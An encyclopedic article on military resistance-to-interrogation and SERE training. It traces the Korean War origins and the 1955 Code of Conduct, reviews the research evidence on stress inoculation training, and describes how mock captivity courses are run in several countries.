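# Stress inoculation and resistance-to-interrogation training for military personnel

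## Why armed forces began to rehearse captivity

Resistance-to-interrogation training prepares military personnel for capture by an enemy who will question them, threaten them and try to use them. In its central exercise, mock captivity, instructors playing the enemy capture the trainees, hold them in a makeshift prison and interrogate them. In the United States and NATO, the exercise is part of a wider programme called SERE (Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape), which also teaches people cut off behind enemy lines to live off the land and avoid capture. Britain, Canada and Sweden usually call the training "conduct after capture". "Resistance" here has the narrow meaning of limiting what a captor gains from a prisoner, whether information, propaganda or cooperation. The captor's attempt to gain these things is called exploitation.

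The theory is that people withstand a stress better if they have already met it in a milder, safer form. Psychologists later formalized this idea as stress inoculation training, which explains stress, teaches coping skills and then rehearses them under graded pressure, but the armed forces did not start from the psychology. During the Second World War MI9, a branch of British military intelligence, taught aircrew how to evade capture and escape, and the United States copied the scheme. The Korean War shifted attention from getting away to holding out in captivity.

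### The prisoners of Korea

Chinese and North Korean forces captured 7,190 Americans between 1950 and 1953, most of them in the winter fighting that followed China's entry into the Korean War. *POW The Fight Continues After the Battle* (Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, 1955) reports that 2,730 of them, or 38 percent, died in the camps. *The Code of Conduct* (Wolters, 1971), a Naval War College thesis, gives the comparable figure for the Second World War as 11 percent.

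Most of the survivors had never heard of the methods their captors used on them. Interrogators asked a prisoner about military matters, his home and his schooling, then made him write his life story and rewrite it at greater length. They called him a liar over any discrepancy and used what he had written as material for the next session. Political officers ran compulsory lectures and debates. Prisoners who went along, the "progressives", might get better food and tobacco and often authority over the others, while "reactionaries" tended to stay in harsher conditions. The captors usually segregated officers, and they removed any leader who emerged among the remaining prisoners.

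The American public mostly saw the results: propaganda broadcasts, peace petitions, and confessions that the United States had waged germ warfare. When the fighting ended, 21 American prisoners refused to go home. "Brainwashing", a word the journalist Edward Hunter had brought into English in 1950, seemed to explain all of this.

The advisory committee that the Secretary of Defense appointed in May 1955 thought the word "brainwashing" explained rather little. It found that captors had used prolonged mental and physical coercion to extract confessions from some prisoners, but that most had gone through intensive political indoctrination instead. The captors had not drugged prisoners; withholding food or sleep worked as well and was more practical. The committee judged that few of the 21 Americans who refused repatriation were sincere converts. Some were accused of informing on fellow prisoners,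 which gave them a good reason not to return.

How badly the prisoners had behaved depends almost entirely on what one counts as misconduct. Military intelligence agencies screened the 4,428 men who came back and questioned the conduct of 565. They cleared 373 of these or dropped the case, which left 192 chargeable with serious offences, or one in 23. Wolters repeats a much higher figure, that nearly a third of the captured Americans collaborated as informers or propagandists. *The Armed Forces Code of Conduct* (Lamar, Merritt and Sawhill, 1974), a study by three Air Force colonels who had spent between five and eight years as prisoners in North Vietnam, gives the same figure. The two numbers can both be right, since a man who signed a peace petition in exchange for better food might count as a collaborator without having done anything a court would try. The committee found that only a handful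 of prisoners had met the strictest standard, which was to say nothing beyond name, rank, number and date of birth.

In *March to Calumny* (1963), Albert Biderman, a sociologist who had studied returned Air Force prisoners, argued that popular accounts had inflated the misconduct of a minority into a story of national moral decay, and that the Korea prisoners had behaved no worse than Americans in earlier wars. In a passage that Lamar and colleagues quote, he also observes that earlier wars had led people to demand better legal protection for prisoners, whereas after Korea attention shifted to what was wrong with the prisoners themselves. The committee's own figures give Biderman a good deal of support, and its covering letter says that much of the bad publicity rested on misconceptions. But his argument is a stronger objection to the moral panic than to training. If nearly everyone gave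 the interrogators something, and few knew what to expect, there was a case for preparing people even if none of them were traitors.

### The Code of Conduct

The committee's ten members, five civilian officials and five retired generals and admirals, had two months to work. Their hardest decision was what to tell prisoners to say. One camp wanted prisoners to give only their name, rank, service number and date of birth. This position is the hard line, also called the Spartan code at the time. Specialists in interrogation replied that prisoners could not hold to this, and doctors and psychiatrists generally agreed that everyone has a breaking point. At the other extreme, a magazine writer had proposed that the United States let prisoners sign or broadcast anything and announce in advance that such statements were worthless.

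The advisory committee objected to the second proposal on legal as well as patriotic grounds. The Soviet Union and its allies had entered a reservation to Article 85 of the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, under which a prisoner convicted of war crimes lost the treaty's protection. A prisoner who signed a confession to germ warfare could therefore lose his legal status, including his right to go home before serving his sentence.

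The committee set the first limit as strictly as possible, allowing a prisoner to give only the four facts, and set further limits in case he was forced past it. He was to keep resisting at each one, and even at the last to protect vital military information and stay loyal to his country and comrades. Later teaching develops this into fallback resistance, in which a prisoner who can no longer refuse gives as little of value as he can, recovers and resists again.

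President Eisenhower issued the Code of Conduct as Executive Order 10631 on 17 August 1955. Its six short articles commit service members to defend the country, never to surrender voluntarily, to keep resisting and try to escape if captured, to keep faith with fellow prisoners, to limit what they tell an interrogator, and to remember that they remain responsible for their actions. The fifth article, which caused the trouble, read, "I am bound to give only name, rank, service number, and date of birth". In it, service members also promised to evade further questions "to the utmost of my ability".

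Anyone who memorised the article without reading the committee's reasoning could easily take "only" at face value. Some of the drafters had worried about this. According to Lamar and colleagues, the acting chairman wanted to keep the language of the Geneva Convention and trusted the accompanying training guidance to prevent misreadings. The guidance did not prevent them, and by the same account only the Air Force consistently taught the article as the committee had meant it. In 1977 President Carter removed the word "only" and changed the wording to "I am required to give".

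The committee also recommended two remedies, which are easily confused because psychologists later used the word "inoculation" for both. Against interrogators, it wanted a special training programme in ways of resisting. Against indoctrination, it wanted education, because former prisoners had testified that they could not answer Marxist arguments they had never met, while some factory workers had shrugged off the lectures because they already knew the arguments from home. In the early 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire, who drew on the same worries about Korea, turned this observation about prior exposure into a theory of attitude inoculation. In his experiments, people read weakened attacks on a belief they had never heard anyone question, together with rebuttals, and afterwards held on to the belief better when a stronger attack came. McGuire's method protects an opinion against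 argument, whereas stress inoculation is meant to protect a person's ability to function under fear, pain or exhaustion. A prisoner may need both, but success with one is little evidence of success with the other, since someone who wins every debate with a political officer may still sign a confession after a week without sleep.

### From survival schools to levels A, B and C

Air Force survival schools had run a form of resistance training even before Korea. After 1955 the other services added their own, and for about two decades they taught noticeably different things. Lamar and colleagues interviewed the officers responsible and described the programmes as they had developed up to 1974:

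- The Air Force put trainees through simulated prison compounds in which each person faced interrogation and practised several ways of resisting. Giving only the four facts was one of them; telling a prepared cover story was another.
- The Navy began with a course of about five days that included demonstrations of interrogation. From 1959 it offered individual interrogation, but in practice only to trainees whom the instructors caught during the evasion exercise. It taught the hard line until the late 1960s.
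- The Army gave every recruit six to twelve hours covering the Code, survival and escape, and gave high-risk personnel about forty more. Its official policy stayed hard line until at least 1971, with the threat of court-martial for saying more.
- The Marine Corps, on its commandant's orders, ran a SERE course with no prison compound at all.

One Navy commander remembered a student asking whether writing a letter home, with his wife's name and address on it, would break the rule. The instructor had no answer. The question was fair, because the doctrine covered only the first line of resistance, and it shows how little some of the men who later went to Vietnam had learned about what to do once that line failed.

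The training was later standardised. By December 1985, the Department of the Army's *Code of Conduct, Survival, Evasion, Resistance, and Escape (SERE) Training* (1985) divided it into levels A, B and C, under a Defense Department directive that applied to all the services. The Department of Defense's *Code of Conduct (CoC) Training and Education* (2001) gives the clearest public definitions. Level A was the minimum for everyone and was taught on entry. Level B was for people at moderate risk of capture, such as members of ground combat units. Level C was for those at significant or high risk, including at least combat aircrews, special operations forces and military attachés.

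That instruction was no longer on the Department of Defense's list of current instructions in October 2025. The list includes the department's *Personnel Recovery (PR) Education and Training* (2016), but that is a controlled document, closed to the public. The only public guidance at department level is a broad principle in a directive from the Department of Defense (2009), which requires the services to match training to each person's risk of isolation or exploitation. The services' own rules specify who attends.

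The most detailed attendance rules come from the Department of the Air Force (2025). Level A of SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape) training is now a computer-based course and the minimum for anyone deploying. Level C is mandatory for crews of fighters, bombers and the U-2 reconnaissance aircraft, for rescue and special operations aircrews, for special warfare airmen, and for the SERE specialists and SERE-certified psychologists who support the programme. A September 2025 memorandum replaced the attendance table for up to a year but did not change the Level C list.

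Crews of tankers and transport aircraft must take only "advanced Level B", but the label may mislead. Advanced Level B is the first of the two courses that make up the Air Force's Level C; the second covers long-term survival and evasion. The Air Force accepts another service's Level C course in place of the first, so the first probably includes the resistance training, and a tanker pilot may go through much the same mock captivity as a fighter pilot.

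In the Army, Level C training is mandatory for pilots and special operations personnel, according to Army Times' *SERE school commander debunks myths, wants more volunteers*, which covered a class at Fort Rucker, Alabama, in May 2022. The school trained about 1,400 people a year and left about 600 places unfilled. Its commander wanted more ordinary infantry to attend, reasoning that a large war against Russia or China could cut off whole units, whereas recent wars had isolated individuals. The Navy teaches at two sites. The Naval Education and Training Command's *Navy Survival, Evasion, Resistance, and Escape Psychology Program* (2025) puts a psychologist qualified in resistance training in charge of psychological oversight at both.

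Other countries run similar programmes. Britain's Defence SERE Training Organisation is at RAF St Mawgan in Cornwall, and Britain reserves the full practical course for "prone to capture" personnel, chiefly aircrew and special forces. Sweden trains at its armed forces' survival school in Karlsborg. Canada's forces teach conduct after capture in the classroom, then through an exercise in captivity.

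### Four things "it works" could mean

A claim that such training works could refer to at least four results, and the Korean record already shows them coming apart.

One is information withheld, which is hard to measure because a prisoner seldom knows what the captor has already learned, and most military secrets go out of date. The hard line avoids this difficulty by counting every answer beyond the four facts as a loss, but that leads to some odd judgments. At an interrogation centre near Pyongyang that prisoners called Pak's Palace, one officer convinced his questioners that he was the stupidest man in the service and received only a contemptuous slap. He must have said a fair amount to convince them, but it is doubtful that they learned anything from it.

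Refusals to make propaganda are easier to count than refusals to give information, because a captor who obtains a confession will usually publish it. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War lists 78 men as under duress to confess to germ warfare, of whom 38 signed and 40 did not. A prisoner can withhold information and still produce propaganda. In a survey of returned Vietnam prisoners that Lamar and colleagues analysed, 26 percent said that under significant pain, early in captivity, they had written propaganda statements or made recordings; 13 percent said they had given up information they believed militarily significant. A cover story helps protect a secret, but it is not much use to a prisoner whose captors have given him a script to read.

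Composure during captivity means thinking clearly, staying clean, looking after the sick and keeping some kind of order. All of this broke down in the worst Korean camps, and the committee attributed deaths to the loss of leadership and discipline. Composure presumably helps prisoners resist, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Some of the prisoners facing the most serious charges had informed on others or made broadcasts with no sign of coercion, and at least one had asked for the job.

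The last is mental health afterwards, which can conflict with the first two because refusing may bring more punishment, and that may do more lasting damage. What prisoners have been taught also matters. A prisoner who believes it is a crime to give more than his name, rank, service number and date of birth will blame himself more if he does. Lamar and colleagues trace a great deal of anguish among the Vietnam prisoners to the services' conflicting versions of Article V. The Code deals mainly with information and propaganda, while stress inoculation deals most directly with composure and later health. An experiment that finds trainees are calmer is therefore evidence about composure, and it would have to test separately whether they would keep a secret or refuse to sign a propaganda statement.

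## How stress inoculation training works and what trials show

Donald Meichenbaum, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, developed stress inoculation training in the early 1970s to treat phobias. Therapists later used it for pain and anger, and others used it with anxious students, teachers and hospital patients. The name is an analogy with vaccination, because trainees face enough stress to activate their defences but not enough to overwhelm them.

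Meichenbaum described the method as a set of general principles, so two courses with the same name may have little in common beyond their three phases.

### The three phases

The trainer begins by explaining how stress affects the body, attention and judgement, and asks trainees how they have handled stressful events. In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston adapted the method for people in dangerous or demanding jobs. They want the opening briefing to cover how trainees will feel, what is likely to happen around them and what they can do about it. They cite research in which people under stress mistook ordinary symptoms, such as a pounding heart, for signs of catastrophe. Someone monitoring his heartbeat also has less attention for his task. They note that the military often gives people only the minimum information they need.

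The second phase teaches coping skills. Trainees may learn slow breathing and muscle relaxation, or how to notice an unhelpful thought ("I can't take any more of this") and replace it with an instruction about the next step. Meichenbaum also wanted people to treat a bad reaction as a cue to use these skills, for example by breathing slowly at the first sign of panic. For tasks that never vary, trainers can add overlearning, which means drilling a response well past the point where the trainee gets it right. In one experiment that Driskell and Johnston describe, soldiers who had overlearned how to strip and reassemble a machine gun made 65 percent fewer errors eight weeks later than a comparison group. However, people may keep giving a drilled response after it has stopped being the right one, which is also a risk with the hard line.

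In the third phase, trainees use these skills under stress, at first perhaps only in imagination, then in role-play, then in conditions closer to the real ones. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US Air Force, reviewed the method in *Enhancing Performance Under Stress* (2014). The review repeats advice from the psychologists Giora Keinan and Nehemia Friedland to raise the intensity only after the trainee has succeeded at the current level, and to stop at a ceiling trainees know in advance. Without a known ceiling, trainees may come to expect real conditions to be far worse than they are.

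An invented example shows how the phases fit together. Suppose a helicopter crew member has to learn to keep to a short cover story under questioning:

1. An instructor explains what questioning tends to do to people, including the dry mouth and the urge to fill a silence. He also describes the hardest session she will face.
2. She learns the story until she can tell it without effort. She practises slow breathing and a way of getting back to the story after a slip. Nobody puts any pressure on her yet.
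3. A colleague questions her politely for five minutes.
4. A stranger questions her, interrupts and calls her a liar. She contradicts herself twice, so the next session stays at this level.
5. Once she can manage that, two people question her late in the evening after a tiring day. This is the ceiling.

The decision at step 4 makes the sequence graded. A course that moves everyone up on a fixed timetable also raises the stress, but some trainees will reach the hardest session without having coped with an easier one.

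### Why it might work

Driskell and Johnston expect benefits from familiarity with the stressful setting, practised skill, and confidence. All three could contribute, but they lead to different predictions about which courses will succeed.

If the training works mainly through familiarity, a good briefing should help even without practice, and it should help less when events differ from the description. A 1996 experiment by Inzana and colleagues, which Driskell and Johnston summarise, gives some support to the first prediction. People made decisions at a computer under high or normal stress. Under high stress, those who had been briefed on what to expect made fewer errors, reported less anxiety and felt more confident than those who had received only general instructions.

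If skill matters more, exposure to stress should achieve little unless people practise something while under it, and their performance could improve even if they stay frightened. A study of dart players, reported by Low, Sandercock and colleagues in *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, fits this well. Players who had practised throwing under pressure kept up their standard in a later high-pressure test, while players who had only experienced the pressure got worse, though both groups were still anxious. RAND found only one randomised study that compared the separate phases with the whole course, a 1984 trial with nurses under stress at work. The full course did best, and skills training contributed most.

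Confidence here means self-efficacy, the belief that one can do what a situation requires. People acquire it by succeeding at something hard, so on this account trainees who fail throughout will gain little and may leave worse off. Driskell and Johnston cite a 1988 study by Keinan as evidence that stress training works only when trainees experience some success. This limits how hard military instructors can make an exercise, though they may be tempted to judge it by how many people it breaks. It also limits how closely a simulation should match the real situation. Driskell and Johnston think absolute fidelity is impossible, because trainees know they are safe, and often undesirable, because too much stress leaves little chance of doing the task well.

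### The 1996 meta-analysis

The main statistical test of the method is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) included only studies that clearly followed Meichenbaum's approach and compared trained people with a control group. Meichenbaum's own review had listed more than 200 publications, but many were case studies or treatments that mixed several methods. Only 37 studies, with 1,837 participants in total, met these stricter criteria, and 17 of the 37 were doctoral dissertations.

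Saunders and colleagues analyzed three outcomes separately. Performance anxiety is fear of a particular task, such as an exam or a speech. State anxiety is how anxious a person feels at the moment, whatever the cause. Performance is how well the person does the task. They expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means training made no difference and values nearer 1 mean a larger benefit.

| Outcome | Number of tests | Overall effect | Compared with people who got nothing | Compared with people who got equal time |
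|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance anxiety | 19 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| State anxiety | 40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Performance | 11 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.30 is a useful effect. On the usual statistical assumptions, it means that about 73 in 100 trained people would do better than the average untrained person, compared with 50 in 100 if the training had no effect. About 88 in 100 would feel less performance anxiety than the average untrained person. Saunders and colleagues conclude that it is easier to make people less anxious about a task than to make them better at it.

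The last two columns of the table help separate the effect of the training from the effect of the attention that comes with it. Some control groups waited, while others spent the same amount of time on something else. The benefits for anxiety were clearly smaller when compared with the second kind of group, so part of the relief came from taking any course at all. The benefits for performance were not smaller in that comparison, but it rests on only two tests, which is too few to rely on.

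Saunders and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the training works better or worse. More sessions brought larger reductions in anxiety. Reaching the average effect took six or seven sessions for performance anxiety and four or five for state anxiety, though even one session helped somewhat. The number of sessions made no difference to performance. The researchers suspect this is because most courses concentrated on calming people down, which may be necessary for doing better under stress but not enough.

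Courses in which people imagined the stressful situation reduced performance anxiety more than courses in which they acted it out (effect sizes of 0.61 and 0.27), but acting it out improved performance much more (0.48 against 0.16). This is probably the meta-analysis's most useful finding for anyone designing a captivity course, because trainees who only imagine an interrogation may feel readier for one without being much better prepared.

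Group size may be a problem for the armed forces, which rarely train people one at a time. The benefit for performance fell as groups grew, and the line that Saunders and colleagues fitted to their data reaches zero at about 15 trainees. That estimate is based on only 11 tests, too few to treat it as a limit. For performance anxiety, larger groups were associated with better results. Saunders and colleagues still expected useful effects in groups of eight to ten.

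The training helped people of normal anxiety as well as the highly anxious, which seems reassuring for military use. Less qualified trainers, mostly master's students working under academic supervision, did slightly better than more qualified ones, but this is weak evidence about how survival instructors would do. The effects on anxiety were as large in schools, hospitals and other field settings as in laboratories, though only one of the tests of performance took place in the field.

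RAND points out that the pooled studies mostly concerned exams and academic work. Saunders and colleagues could not test whether graduated practice, a central part of the method in which the stress rises step by step, works better than other kinds of practice, because too few of the studies had used it. The evidence that stress inoculation works therefore comes largely from courses without the gradual increase in stress that the name implies.

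### Practice under pressure

Low and colleagues filled part of this gap with a later meta-analysis of what sports psychologists call pressure training. People practise a physical skill under added pressure, such as a cash prize, a forfeit like cleaning the changing room, a watching coach, or an opponent who shoots back with soap bullets. They found 14 suitable studies, ten in sport and four in police work, with 394 participants in total. All four police studies trained shooting, and three came from overlapping research teams.

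The control groups practised as much as the others, but without the pressure. This is a stricter test than most studies in the 1996 meta-analysis used, and training under pressure still improved performance. The average benefit was 0.85 standard deviations, or 0.67 after Low and colleagues removed one study of police tactical trainees with an unusually large effect. At the lower estimate, which has a margin of error from 0.41 to 0.94, about 75 in 100 people trained under pressure would perform better than the average person trained without it. In one of the police studies, officers trained under pressure shot 14 percent more accurately at an opponent than the control group did.

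Only one of the 14 studies combined the pressure with lessons in mental skills. In the others, people apparently found their own ways of adapting. This suggests that for a well-defined skill, practising under pressure may be most of what a person needs. It also casts doubt on Meichenbaum's second phase, or at least on the idea that coping must always be taught explicitly. It doesn't refute the trial with nurses, because getting through a hospital shift is a very different problem from putting a golf ball.

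More training did not bring better results. The courses ranged from one session to 46, and the three studies with more than five sessions had the smallest average effect, 0.42. The margin of error is wide, from −0.65 to 1.50, because the three studies' results differed so much. We therefore can't conclude that long courses are worse, but the finding is consistent with the earlier result that extra sessions did not change performance. Low and colleagues suggest that long courses might make the benefit last longer.

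Few studies have tested whether the benefits of pressure training last or carry over to other situations. Only one of the 14 studies tested people again after a delay. None tested whether practising one skill under pressure improved another, and most gave the final test under the same artificial pressure used in training. A two-year study of elite young cricketers found that trained players did better in real matches, but it measured their overall performance, not their performance in tense moments. The lack of follow-up matters more for captivity training than for sports such as golf, because a pilot may be captured years after his survival course.

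Training scenarios can also fail to cause enough stress. Schilder, Withagen and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the applicability of virtual battle space for stress management training*, put 20 military personnel through two combat scenarios on a simulator, and neither produced the stress response the researchers had expected. Mock captivity probably causes too much stress, judging by the stress hormones that other researchers have measured in trainees.

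### Whether to master the skill first

RAND advised the Air Force to make sure trainees have mastered the relevant skills before exposing them to stress. Driskell and Johnston give the same advice, arguing that noise, danger and confusion interfere with learning something new. They cite work by Friedland and Keinan in support of phased training, in which people learn the basics in simple conditions and face realistic ones later.

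Low and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that people might not need to master a skill before practising it under pressure, because novices in their studies gained about as much from pressure as experienced performers did. But all the studies of novices used a single session, and people can learn a simple task under mild pressure when they may not be able to learn during a frightening exercise. RAND's order of teaching the skill first seems safer for a captivity course, because a trainee who first tries out a cover story while cold, tired and hooded will mostly learn that it didn't work.

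RAND studied stress training for battlefield airmen, chiefly the pararescuemen who recover downed crews and the combat controllers who direct aircraft from the ground. It found that the Air Force gave them some education about stress and a lot of exposure to it, but little training in coping skills. The plan of instruction for pararescuemen contained four hours on stress and performance in a preparatory course and six more spread over ten weeks, while the plan for combat controllers contained none. RAND recommended a curriculum in coping skills, practice with the stressors that airmen had met on deployment, and measures of whether the training worked. It also warned that training without time to recover between stressful episodes does not toughen people, and asked for psychologists and medical staff to oversee the exposure.

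RAND found limited research on which parts of stress inoculation training are necessary and how much exposure people need, and almost none on how to choose the stressors.

### Trials with military personnel

McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) reported the most encouraging military trial in *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*. They randomly assigned 30 people with no flying experience to ordinary simulator training or to a version that added stress training. The stressor in the simulator was a cold pressor, in which the trainee puts part of the body into ice-cold water. RAND reports that the stress-trained group then flew a real aircraft better, according to both the aircraft's data and the instructors' ratings. They did not report feeling less stressed than the others. Like the dart players, they seem to have learned to perform well under stress rather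 than to feel less of it.

RAND found another positive result in a study of cold-water immersion. People who had learned mental skills increased their breath-holding time from 25 seconds to 44, while a matched group's time fell from 24 seconds to 21.

In a larger practical test, reported by Cigrang, Todd and Carbone in 2000, a course modelled on stress inoculation made no difference to how many recruits completed Air Force basic training. RAND argues for discounting this result because all the recruits had already been referred for a psychological evaluation and may not have wanted to stay, and because more than half of the discharges were for medical reasons. These are fair points, but RAND could also have criticized the flight trial for having only 30 participants.

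Laurel Hourani and her colleagues ran trials to test whether training before deployment protects mental health afterwards. For *Toward Preventing Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, Hourani, Tueller and colleagues (2016) assigned 351 Marines, in groups, to training or a control condition. The course followed the three phases closely. Marines learned about combat stress, practised breathing exercises with equipment that showed them their bodily responses, and then used the breathing while watching a stressful multimedia presentation. Measurements of some of the Marines confirmed that the breathing lowered their physical arousal.

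After deployment, 259 of the Marines answered a survey. The training appeared to protect against post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but only among those who had reported no mental health problems at the start. Few Marines in either group screened positive for PTSD, so a handful of cases could have changed the result.

In the follow-up, *Effect of stress inoculation training with relaxation breathing on perceived stress*, Hourani, Tueller and colleagues (2018) randomised soldiers and followed them for one to two years. The training had no overall effect on perceived stress or PTSD symptoms. There was slight evidence that it might prevent hyperarousal (being constantly on edge) among mentally healthy soldiers who had no particular interest in learning to control stress. Subgroup findings like this often turn out to be chance, and the researchers did not recommend the course as a general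 preventive measure. Learning to breathe slowly evidently changes the body's responses during training, but it is much less clear whether it has any effect a year later.

Recent studies have not settled whether stress inoculation training works. *Select them well, train them better!* (2026) compares two groups of candidates for Germany's army special forces between 2023 and 2025. One group had three days of training in psychological combat readiness, and the other had three half-days of relaxation exercises four weeks later. Candidates were not randomly assigned, and those in different groups may have talked to each other. Stress inoculation also teaches relaxation as a coping skill, so the study partly compares more training with less.

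For *Making the best better* (2025), Ytterbøl, Collins and MacPherson interviewed special forces operators in Norway at four stages of a performance psychology programme before a deployment. Such interviews can show what the operators found useful, but not whether they performed better. *Resilience enhancement interventions for disaster rescue workers* (2025), a review of training for rescue workers, includes two older military studies. In a Chinese trial of 396 personnel, those who took a coping course reported better coping immediately afterwards. Among 189 American soldiers who took a resilience course, resilience and morale were lower 90 days later. The American study had no comparison group, so something other than the course may have caused the decline.

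The broadest review of the military evidence, *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* (Jones, Smith and colleagues, 2022), examined 34 studies of performance under stress, on tasks from marksmanship to simulated captivity. It found no training method that was consistently associated with better performance across different kinds of task. Benefits were generally clearer on cognitive tests than in the field.

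### Whether the benefit carries over

The training trials described so far measured anxiety, exam results, shooting, flying, graduation and symptoms of trauma, but none measured resistance to a hostile questioner. Anyone who cites them in support of resistance-to-interrogation training assumes that what people learned carries over to a different task or kind of stress (transfer).

Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) tested this directly in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?* The participants, who according to RAND came from a Navy technical school, performed a laboratory task. Driskell and Johnston's earlier chapter describes the design of what appears to be the same study, which had two experiments.

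In the first experiment, each person performed the task three times. They first did it before any training, under either loud noise or time pressure. The researchers then gave everyone a short course on the stressor they had just faced, which explained it, taught skills such as keeping attention on the task, and let people practise under simulated stress. Everyone then repeated the task under the same stressor. For the last trial, the researchers swapped the stressors, so people who had trained for noise now worked under time pressure, and vice versa.

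The second experiment applied the same principle to a change of task. People trained for one task under stress, performed it, and then did the other task under stress without having trained for it.

In both experiments, people performed better and reported less stress after the training, and they kept these benefits when the stressor or the task was new. The last trial was designed to be unfamiliar, which counts against familiarity as the only explanation. The results fit better with a general skill, such as bringing attention back to the task, though a gain in confidence could also explain them.

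One reason for caution is that the design compares people mainly with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement in the first experiment could be ordinary practice at a task they were doing for the third time. The second experiment is less open to this objection because the task changed. Other research shows that training can fail to transfer even to fairly similar tasks or conditions. Driskell and Johnston cite a study in which training in calm conditions improved people's decisions in calm conditions but not under time pressure, and another in which practising two tasks separately did not improve people's ability to do both at once.

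Transferring training to interrogation is a much bigger step than transferring it from noise to time pressure. Noise and time pressure interfere with a task from outside, and a person can learn to pay them little attention and carry on. A prisoner can't do this with an interrogator, because dealing with the interrogator is the task. The interrogator also changes his approach according to what is working. A direct test would give trainees information to protect, train a random half of them, and have skilled questioners try to get the information without knowing who had been trained.

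## How a mock captivity course runs

A captivity course usually follows the order of stress inoculation. The trainee spends about a week in a classroom, goes into the field to practise survival and evasion, and ends the course as a prisoner. The time spent on each stage varies a good deal. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger* (Lieberman, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) describes the two-week course at the US Navy's school in Brunswick, Maine, which had a week of lessons, several days in the field and several days of captivity. *Catecholaminergic Adaptation to Extreme Military Stress* (Grzesik-Pietrasiewicz, Łach and colleagues, 2025) describes a special forces course in which captivity alone took about a week.

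Sweden's captivity exercise lasts about 24 hours and is part of a two-week course. For *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* (2022), Wisén, Larsson and colleagues followed 53 trainees through the exercise. They explain more openly than most researchers how the instructors steer it.

The most detailed public source on American practice is *Pre-Academic Laboratory (PREAL) Operating Instructions* (2002), a staff handbook that the US government has since released. It covers a mock detention for special units at a site near Spokane, Washington, held before the classroom lessons partly to show trainees how much they had to learn. In the scenario, a foreign government detained them in peacetime. The handbook stresses that the exercise differed from the basic Air Force course, so an ordinary pilot may have gone through something rather different.

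### What trainees learn in the classroom

Swedish trainees spend the first week learning methods that make survival in captivity more likely. They learn how to make themselves valuable to a captor and how to use information strategically to stay valuable. This is hard to reconcile with the American habit of judging a prisoner by how little he reveals. A prisoner who gives up information in small amounts may live longer, but he has to decide, while frightened and tired, what he can safely reveal.

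Giving only the four facts spares the prisoner that decision. They are easy to remember and impossible to contradict, and they give the interrogator nothing to build a conversation on. But the U.S. Army's *Prisoner-of-War Resistance* (1981), a field manual for trainers, calls it unrealistic to expect anyone to spend years in confinement reciting only those facts. It allows a prisoner to fill in the card that reports his capture, discuss his health and write letters home if he is very careful about what he puts in them. This answers the question about letters that had once stumped a Navy instructor. The manual tells prisoners to resist giving confessions, personal histories, answers to questionnaires and propaganda recordings.

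The manual also teaches fallback resistance, for which Lamar and colleagues give two reasons. Captors could easily exploit the guilt of men who thought they had broken the Code. And in North Vietnam, men who held out until they could no longer think clearly often gave more than the interrogator had originally wanted.

A prisoner who knows he is allowed to fall back might do it too soon. The doctrine depends on his recognising his own limit, but the U.S. Army manual warns that pain, hunger and lack of sleep damage judgement without the people affected noticing. This is a reason to practise the decision in an exercise, where an instructor can tell the trainee afterwards whether he gave way too early or too late.

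Cover stories need more preparation than the hard line, because the prisoner has to tell the same story every time and his companions have to tell one that fits. In the American exercise of 2002, interrogators looked for contradictions within a trainee's answers and between his answers and those of others, so a detail that seemed harmless in the first session could cause trouble in the second.

Prisoners need contact with one another to agree on a story and to keep their chain of command. Under the U.S. Army manual, prisoners should try to make contact immediately after capture, by any means available. They may need to learn how to do this beforehand. American prisoners in North Vietnam invented a code that they tapped between cells, and Lamar and colleagues report that some men had trouble joining in because nobody had yet found a way to teach it to them.

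### How the Navy and Air Force taught Article V

Before Vietnam, the school an American attended largely determined whether he learned anything beyond the hard line. Lamar and colleagues asked eight former prisoners, who were then studying at two war colleges, about their training. The four Navy officers in the group all described hard-line training. One could not remember anyone mentioning cover stories. Instructors had told another to stick to the facts if he did give information, so that he could repeat them the next time. He thought this was very bad advice. A prisoner who follows it gives his captors accurate intelligence.

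Two of the four Air Force officers had trained at Stead Air Force Base in Nevada. One, who went there in 1958, learned to resist either by giving only the four facts or by making up a story. His instructors warned him that the story had proved harder to keep up in Korea. The other attended in 1965 and also learned about cover stories. The remaining two officers had not been to Stead and remembered only the hard line. The difference between the services therefore seems to have come mainly from the Stead course, which not everyone in the Air Force took.

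The sample was only eight people, and Lamar and his co-authors were Air Force officers criticising the other services. But the Navy officers' own recollections support their criticism.

In its General Order No. 4 of 1957, the Navy recognised that torture might force a prisoner to give more than his name, rank, service number and date of birth, but its training did not teach him what to do then. This began to change in the late 1960s, when the Navy introduced a seminar of about three days for tactical air crews, partly because of testimony from an officer who had escaped from a prison camp in Laos. By 1973 the Navy was teaching the hard line as a technique of resistance, much as the Air Force had done for years.

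### Capture and the holding cell

After classroom lessons, trainees practise living in the open and avoiding capture. This took five to seven days on the special forces course that Grzesik-Pietrasiewicz and colleagues describe. The soldiers found food and water, built shelters and navigated, with little to eat and little sleep.

In Sweden, three groups of trainees had different experiences before captivity. One group spent 48 hours on an exercise that included hiding from instructors in a small town, and spent several hours in a heat chamber on the last night. Instructors captured them as they returned for what they thought was a day off. The other two groups had the previous evening free and arrived rested and fed. The Swedish school has removed stress positions, rough handling and exposure to heat or cold from captivity itself, mainly because of the risk of injury, but some trainees still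 begin it hungry and short of sleep.

During captivity, Swedish trainees wear prison clothing and sometimes a hood. They wait in a large, unfurnished concrete room with unpleasant smells and noises while a hostile guard watches them. They spend some of the time with other trainees and some of it alone. Instructors take them out one by one for scenarios the school calls "ploys", mostly interrogations. The questioners shout, threaten and insult, give false information, pose moral dilemmas and try to set trainees against each other. Every trainee faces the same ploys in the same order, but their length and intensity depend partly on what the trainee does.

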